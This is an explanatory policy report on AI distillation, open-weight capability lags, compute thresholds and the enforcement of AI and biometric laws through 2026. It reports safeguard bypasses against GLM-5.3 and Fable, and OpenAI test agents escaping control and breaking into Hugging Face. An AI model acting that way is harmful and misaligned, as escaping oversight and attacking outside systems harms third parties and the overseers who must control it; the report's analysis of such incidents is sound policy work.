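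Bans often worked only briefly. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second group. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude while MiniMax was collecting answers from an older one, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. The companies usually got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

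Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the export controls it says its findings justify. But others have made the same accusation. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a national security law website. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three American agencies, including the NSA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint warning that September. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's reports.

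How much a rival gains is less certain. Anthropic says that rapid progress at these companies depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but outsiders can't separate the effect of the copied answers from that of the companies' own research. Counting exchanges doesn't settle the question, because a few thousand well-chosen answers may improve a model more than a million routine ones.

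Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can pass on the stronger model's skills without its safeguards. In Anthropic's own experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the answers contained little on either subject, because it had become better at reasoning in general. A filter that blocks questions about weapons would therefore not be enough to keep a rival from acquiring the ability to answer them.

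Restricting access seems to have protected Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, the public model with stronger safeguards, but gave up because the safeguards interfered. Its staff then sought the same skills from the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

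### How far behind the others are

A rival may also reach the same ability through its own research. To measure how far behind a rival is, researchers usually test its model and find when the best closed model first achieved the same score. If an open-weight model released in August matches the best closed model from April of the same year, the lag is four months.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) applies this method to hacking and computer security. Barry works with Epoch AI, a research group that has published several such estimates and lists them by date in *Open-weight models*.

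| Published | Source | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average since January |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

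These figures don't show a steady trend, partly because they come from different tests. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly over a similar period.

The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One likely reason is that developers practise on the public tests, deliberately or not. If so, the lag that matters to a criminal or a hospital may be longer than the headline figures suggest.

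A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in capability when progress is fast. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, Zhipu's June 2026 model, was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 can't replace those models for a user who needs the best one available, but it might be enough for someone who wants to attack a small company with outdated software.

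### How soon others matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic, it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help, and the company wanted defenders to have it before attackers had anything similar.

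Another American developer caught up almost immediately. AISI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, beside Mythos Preview as one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* mentions a British group that found OpenAI's latest public model as powerful as Mythos. OpenAI's model had safeguards, so its release didn't give everyone Mythos's full abilities, but Anthropic was no longer the only company deciding who could use them.

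Open-weight models took longer. The best one in late June was GLM-5.2, which in AISI's tests performed like closed models from the previous November to February. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature in treating the argument as already pointless by then.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, came closer. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes had it attack a simulated company network that no one was defending, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished the task in one of ten attempts and completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, the best models could use about 20 of them to take full control of the target program,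 while Kimi K3 could not use any to do so.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after the Mythos announcement. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it too could build complete attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. All five researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making an unguarded competitor look dangerous, but CAISI published its own assessment of the model's hacking abilities on September 17, twelve days before theirs.

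This finding and Barry's estimate can both be true, despite their apparent conflict, because the estimate is an overall score and a model can acquire the most worrying skill before it catches up on everything else. If GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind in August, it was level overall with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Open-weight models probably took longer than four months to match Mythos Preview fully, but the restricted release had lost much of its value as a barrier by the end of the summer.

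### How much misuse a refusal prevents

Suppose Heron can help with a certain kind of attack and its developer refuses to allow it. The refusal holds for L months, until an equally good model without the restriction appears. Over a longer period of H months, people try to misuse the ability at a steady rate. Even while the refusal holds, a share e of them get round it. Then

share of use prevented = (1 − e) × L/H

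L/H is the fraction of the period during which the refusal matters, and 1 − e is the fraction of users it stops in that time. With a lead of 9 months, a period of 36 months and 20 percent of users evading the refusal, the refusal prevents 0.8 × 9/36, or 20 percent, of the misuse. A lead of 3 months gives about 7 percent, and a lead of 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's estimate, gives about 14 percent.

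Better enforcement can't make up for a short lead. Even if nobody evaded the refusal, a 9-month lead would prevent only 25 percent of the misuse over three years. Over the next 12 months, though, the same refusal would prevent 60 percent of misuse, even with evasion (e) at 20 percent. People who disagree about whether restrictions are worthwhile may have different periods in mind.

Steady use is a generous assumption, because misuse may grow as more people learn about the ability, leaving less of it in the early months. If use rises from zero in a straight line, only (9/36)², or about 6 percent, of the three-year total occurs in the first nine months, and the refusal prevents about 5 percent. On the other hand, a substitute that is harder to use than Heron would put some people off, so the refusal would still prevent a little misuse after the substitute appeared.

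### What defenders do with the delay

The formula counts uses, but harm also depends on how well people can defend themselves. Suppose defenders use the nine months to fix their software, so that each later attack does half as much damage. The refusal still prevents 20 percent of the harm directly. The defences halve the 75 percent that would have come in the remaining 27 months, which prevents another 37.5 percent. The total is 57.5 percent, almost two-thirds of it from the defences. This calculation credits the delay with all the defensive work, some of which would have happened anyway.

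Project Glasswing put some of this into practice. Its participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became available to attackers, according to Fasano and colleagues. Finding a vulnerability protects users only after someone writes a fix and they install it.

The last step can even create a new danger. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes experiments with Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes the code for a fix before the updated browser reaches everyone. In the experiments, GLM-5.3 used that code to identify the flaw and build an attack that would work on people who didn't yet have the update. It succeeded against six releases, for about $1,000 each. The results suggest that defenders should use part of any head start to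 get updates out faster, as well as to find more flaws.

Extra time helps most when people know what to fix. A software company can repair a flaw in days, while a country might need years to build factories for vaccines against an engineered disease. The only defense against convincing scam emails may be to make people more suspicious. Nine extra months could be very valuable for fixing the software flaw but nearly useless against the disease or the emails.

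### The case for releasing weights

Publishing weights gives people benefits that the developer can't later take away. AISI notes that users can keep their data on their own computers, adapt the model to a particular job and rely on it staying the same. A hospital could test an open-weight model for a year, knowing that the developer won't replace it before the hospital starts using it. Researchers can also examine the model's internal workings, which they can rarely do with a model they access over a network, and AISI does some of its own safety research on open-weight models for this reason.

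Open-weight models also put downward pressure on prices. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with a weaker DeepSeek model. Lower prices help defenders who need to check thousands of programs, but they also help attackers.

Open weights also make users less dependent on a single company or government. When the American export-control order led Anthropic to shut off Fable in June 2026, customers everywhere lost it at once. A foreign company running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. That independence can be incomplete, because a company that relies on Chinese open-weight models still depends on a Chinese developer for the next version, though it can keep using the current one for as long as it likes.

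Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI safety, thinks this overstates the benefit, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face's skilled engineers could deploy a new model during an attack, while most hospitals would have to wait for a supplier to do it.

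The benefits and risks of releasing a model's weights depend on what people can already download. If ten open-weight models draft police reports well, publishing an eleventh makes little difference to misuse and gives users another choice. But releasing the first open-weight model with a new and dangerous ability ends the period L for every developer that had been refusing. A cautious developer could publish its ordinary models freely and hold back the exceptional ones until defenders had prepared. Its rivals would need to wait too, and each could gain customers and attention by publishing first.

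## How rules based on capability have been enforced

A developer gains little by holding back a dangerous model if its rivals publish theirs, but a law could make all of them wait. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union and a few American states have adopted rules that apply to a model based on what it can do or how much computation was used to train it. Two of the American rules ended early, one before any company had to comply. The fastest action was a letter to a single company, and it cited no published threshold.

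### Counting the computation

Developers usually estimate training computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are those in its training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Suppose Heron has 400 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens. Then

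6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

Heron's training compute is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations but below the 10^26 set by the American order of 2023, so its developer would have had extra duties in Europe and nothing to report in the United States under that order.

| Rule | Threshold in training operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting order (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
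| US export rule on weights (January 2025) | 10^26, unpublished weights only | Never enforced |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, with the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, with a similar revenue test | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

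A developer knows how much computation a model will take before training starts, because it has to choose the model's size and reserve the chips. This makes computation a convenient basis for a rule meant to apply early, whereas a test of hacking ability needs a finished model.

Computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was one of the best open-weight models of its time, and DeepSeek built R1 on it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimated training computation is 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, a third of the European threshold.

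Thresholds also go out of date. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, training a model as good as Heron will take 1.8 × 10^25 operations after one year and 0.9 × 10^25 after two, which is below the European threshold. A government can lower the threshold, but it will then cover more models that are no longer remarkable. Training computation also doesn't measure what a model gains after training, when a user gives it better tools or more time to work on a problem.

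These faults matter less if the threshold only decides which developers a regulator should look at first. The EU uses it roughly this way. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list of models with systemic risk. Under the Act's preamble, the count includes the computation a developer uses to generate training data, which resolves one question Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about counting.

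### Two American rules that ended early

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the Commerce Department. Anyone training a model above the reporting threshold, or planning to, had to describe the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun to compel these reports. Few if any models released by then had crossed the threshold, although the requirement also covered planned models. The White House didn't publish the reports, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer changed its plans because of the requirement.

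In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. Presidents can create and end such rules without Congress.

The other rule came out a week before Biden left office. It would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, as well as the weights of any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, so the threshold for control would have risen as open models improved. The second exemption was sensible because restricting a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download better ones.

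Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The rule therefore fails the first of the five questions in the opening section, whether a rule is in force.

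### Europe's powers since August 2026

The EU's duties for the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model of this size. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

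The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order a developer to restrict or recall a model. It can now also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not appear to have used these powers to fine a developer or recall a model yet. Four months is too short to conclude that it won't. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. If an AI case took as long, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before the decision.

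A recall order would work much better on a hosted model than on an open-weight one, because it could not retrieve open-weight copies that people had already downloaded.

There is some evidence that companies changed their conduct before the Commission could punish them. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the Act's duties, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it, so it has to show compliance another way. Several signatories had been publishing safety frameworks before the law applied to them, so it is hard to say how much of their present conduct is due to the law.

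### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 grew out of the veto of SB 1047, which, according to Lawfare, would have required outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. After the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote in response, recommends a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

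The law lets each large developer decide how to manage catastrophic risks, but the developer must publish its plan and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise alarms. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, a single penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

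In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this design as a way to gather evidence, in response to a dilemma much like Collingridge's. The law makes companies disclose what they know so that later laws can be better. The group has close ties to the industry. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised it, has joined OpenAI.

The evidence-gathering started badly, because California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls,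 but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company by hundreds of agents can therefore fall outside all of these categories.

SB 1047 had a wider definition. It would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. That closely matches what happened in July. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

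California can't easily correct the definition. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general revise the key terms by regulation, but the final version only has a state department recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A wider reporting duty would also apply to OpenAI's competitors.

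The law's requirement that developers follow their own plans has led to an accusation but apparently no penalty. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control over its models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had expected enforcement to work this way. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it pointed out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. A missing document is the easiest kind of breach for them to spot, while it would be much harder to notice from outside that a developer had ignored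 an assessment it published.

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares California's law with similar ones passed in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but it cannot be enforced yet because it takes effect in January 2027. A federal law overriding state AI laws, which one Senate draft proposes, could end the act before its first case.

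### Export controls on chips

The American government has more experience controlling the chips that developers need. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded by designing the H800, which had slower links between chips and fell just under the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The government restricted the H800 as well in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip for the Chinese market.

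Unlike the rules on models, these controls have led to convictions. In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas announced they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A Houston business and its owner pleaded guilty. On the day of the announcement, Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, so some of the chips in the case were about to become legal to export with a licence.

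Cases against larger companies can be slow. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Those sales had ended about four years earlier.

Even so, the controls have had an effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. Smugglers have gotten chips past the controls, but they have to buy, hide and ship each one, while someone with a copy of a model's weights can make another copy for almost nothing.

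The government enforces these rules more strictly in some years than in others. By July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025. That was the longest gap since 2008, according to figures that S&P Global (2026) cites. The bureau was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

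### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Three days later, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

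Anthropic could not quickly identify which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The same evening, the company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would comply with the order but called it a misunderstanding.

The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and access capabilities fit for a cyberweapon. Press reports named the partner as Amazon. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other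 public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass.

If Anthropic was right, the order did very little to hinder attackers, because they could use GPT-5.5. The government hasn't published the evidence that would settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global.

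The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use that model again, while the public version stayed unavailable. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

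Judged only by the five questions, this was the most effective of the rules on models. It took effect at once and named a company, which obeyed the same day, and a model with hundreds of millions of users was unavailable for more than two weeks. It is much less clear whether the rule made anyone safer. None of the reported conditions required a specific repair to Fable's safeguards, and most of the people who lost access had done nothing wrong.

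### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for something. Just Security notes that the department had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. This letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

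It cited as legal grounds a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence agencies in listed countries, such as China and Russia. The export regulation is hard to reconcile with an order that also applied to a nurse in Canada.

Anthropic may not have exported anything, which is a harder problem for the government. A foreigner who uses Fable sends it questions and receives answers, but never receives the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law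 did not cover it.

The government could reply that the models' answers are the export. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which Rozenshtein thinks arguably includes a model's instructions for a cyberattack. The government could also point to the risk that foreign rivals will distill the models. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds neither reply convincing. The letter named the two models without specifying any dangerous kind of answer. As for distillation, the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exclude ordinary compiled software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

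A court may never decide the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to strike down the order, but the government withdrew it a week later.

The order was easy to enforce because the weights had stayed on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so the company could switch the models off everywhere. Keeping the weights there also made the order legally doubtful, because the company had arguably not exported them. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, people worldwide would have had copies by the time the letter arrived, and Lutnick could have done little more than stop the company from offering the next version. A government that wants to keep this power has to act before a developer releases the weights. It also depends on the developer's security, because an order to the developer would not stop a thief from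 using a stolen copy.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, but not SB 53. One is the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance law, which people have long used against dangers to a whole community, such as polluting factories.

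The choice is understandable, given that the state had already decided that the attack was not a reportable incident under SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair competition law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. Neither cited law has a computation threshold. Both apply to how OpenAI ran its tests, and would apply to a much smaller company that did the same.

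Bonta alleges that OpenAI left out or removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face contacted it. According to the complaint, the company has since admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

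In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Other developers' models have indeed broken into outside systems during tests. This is a weak defence for OpenAI, though it may be a reason to sue other companies as well.

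The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with only blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. Attorneys general from 15 states had joined in demanding more openness from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Because a developer holds the evidence about its own tests, the regulator needs a way to make the developer hand it over.

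The case gives some support to the view that existing law can deal with AI. No user had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there was no user to prosecute, but the state still found a law to sue under. However, the state took four months to file, and a judgment could take years. A judge might also decide that a brief intrusion into one company's computers does not endanger the public enough to count as a nuisance.

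### Promises to the White House

The federal government's other 2026 measures are voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2, developers may show their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The order does not penalise developers that decline.

The letter to Anthropic came ten days later and changed how the offer looked. By June 26 OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit how models spread.

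A threat of this kind may change conduct faster than a statute, and it can reach developers that no threshold would cover. But other companies can't tell from a private letter to Anthropic what would prompt a similar letter to them. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish the technical characteristics that concern it, so that every developer would know in advance. Until it does, officials can treat two equally capable models differently. When they acted against Fable, they had apparently made no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

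On September 29, leading AI companies signed a set of commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards that auditors should expect of the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

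A company that misses these dates breaks a promise but does not necessarily break the law, though state law could make some of the promises enforceable. In California, a developer that includes outside audits in the safety plan SB 53 requires it to publish must carry them out or risk a penalty. Bonta also alleges, as part of his case against OpenAI, that the company misled the public by describing precautions it did not take. The same argument could apply to a company that announced an audit and never held one.

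## How rules based on use have been enforced, and how the two compare

Only six companies agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord, so officials can monitor each of them. A rule on use may have to reach thousands of employers and shops, and any teenager who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate. People who favour building first accept this because they want the law to apply to whoever causes the harm. Face recognition is a good test of this approach because some states had rules for it long before ChatGPT, and courts have had years to apply them.

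### Illinois and the right to sue

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get people's written consent before it collects their fingerprints, face scans or similar data. Anyone whose data a company takes without consent can sue for $1,000, or for $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people can sue without showing any further injury.

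Hardly anyone used the law until 2015, when Illinois residents sued Facebook. The site had been scanning users' photos and suggesting names for the faces in them. Few people would spend years in court for $1,000, but lawyers combined the claims of about 6.9 million users into a class action, which put at least $6.9 billion at stake. The judge thought Facebook's offer of $550 million was too little, and in February 2021 he approved a settlement of $650 million. Nearly 1.6 million people claimed a share and received about $400 each.

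That November Facebook switched off the system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. It was under pressure from regulators in several places, so it is unclear how much Illinois contributed. The law's effect is clearer for two other companies' products, because both work normally in most other states. Sony does not sell Aibo, a robot dog that learns to recognise its owners' faces, in Illinois, and Google leaves the face-recognition feature of its doorbell cameras switched off there.

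Texas has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can sue under it. The law took effect in 2009, and the first case was filed in 2022, against Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the same feature. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years, more than twice what the Illinois users won. One official can therefore win more from a company than millions of users can, but the Texas law went unenforced for 13 years because no official had decided to act.

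Letting everyone sue has drawbacks too. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan without consent is a separate violation. The burger chain White Castle, whose workers scanned their fingerprints to see their pay slips, estimated that it might owe $17 billion. The next year the legislature limited each person to a single award.

The act also exempts government agencies, and contractors while they work for those agencies. If the software firm in the opening section adapted Heron to search an Illinois police force's recordings for faces, nobody could sue the firm under the act.

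### Clearview AI in Europe and America

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs from the internet and sells police forces a service that finds other pictures of a given face. European regulators and American courts have both dealt with much the same conduct by the company, with very different results.

Regulators in several European countries ordered Clearview to delete their citizens' data and fined it roughly €100 million in total. Solomon (2025), a Greek newsroom that investigated with Italy's IrpiMedia, found that the company had paid none of it. The largest fine, €30.5 million, came from the Dutch authority in September 2024. Clearview can't appeal it because it never objected to the decision, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024).

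The fines don't seem to have changed the company's conduct either. The Dutch authority described a database of more than 30 billion images, and thirteen months later the company claimed more than 60 billion, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). These figures are worldwide, but if the company had stopped collecting European faces, it would presumably have told the regulators.

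Clearview has no office in the European Union and says that European privacy law doesn't apply to it. American courts generally won't collect another country's fines. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. According to Reuters, executives could be personally liable under Austrian law and could even go to prison. That risk may matter to managers who want to travel to Europe, even though the company can keep its money out of Europe indefinitely.

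In the United States, Clearview had to appear in court. In 2022 it settled a suit under the Illinois act by agreeing to stop giving most private companies anywhere in the country access to its database. It also agreed to deny Illinois police access for five years, though police elsewhere could keep using it.

A federal judge approved a settlement in a separate class action against Clearview in March 2025. Clearview didn't have the cash to pay, so the people whose faces it had collected received a claim on 23 percent of the company, worth about $52 million on an earlier valuation, and they now benefit if the company grows. More than 20 state attorneys general had objected, partly because the deal didn't change how Clearview operated.

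### Rite Aid and the Detroit police

Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts. When the system raised an alert, staff might follow the customer, search them or call the police. Many of the matches were wrong. Over five days the system raised more than 900 alerts for a single suspect, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. On another occasion staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

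In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, announced a settlement that banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any algorithms it had built from them. The FTC had no statute specific to face recognition, so it used its general power over unfair business practices. This fits the argument that existing law already covers much misuse of AI.

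The ban was a slow way to protect customers. Rite Aid had stopped using the system more than three years earlier, around the time journalists exposed it. The company was bankrupt and paid no fine. It closed its last shops in October 2025, so the ban soon applied to no one. It probably did more to warn other retailers.

The FTC took action against Rite Aid rather than the firms that supplied its software. One supplier's contract expressly made no promises about accuracy. The FTC blamed Rite Aid for not testing the system, feeding it blurry photographs and failing to train staff, all of which Rite Aid controlled. A rule on the developer would not have covered much of this, though it might have stopped the supplier from selling the system without evidence that it worked.

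Police forces can also be sued, though less easily than shops. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches because software had matched his old driving licence photo to a poor picture from a security camera. He sued, and in June 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face-recognition match alone.

Williams could sue because a detective questioning him revealed that a computer had picked his photograph. A suspect who isn't told about the software will probably assume that a witness made a mistake.

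### Hiring in New York City

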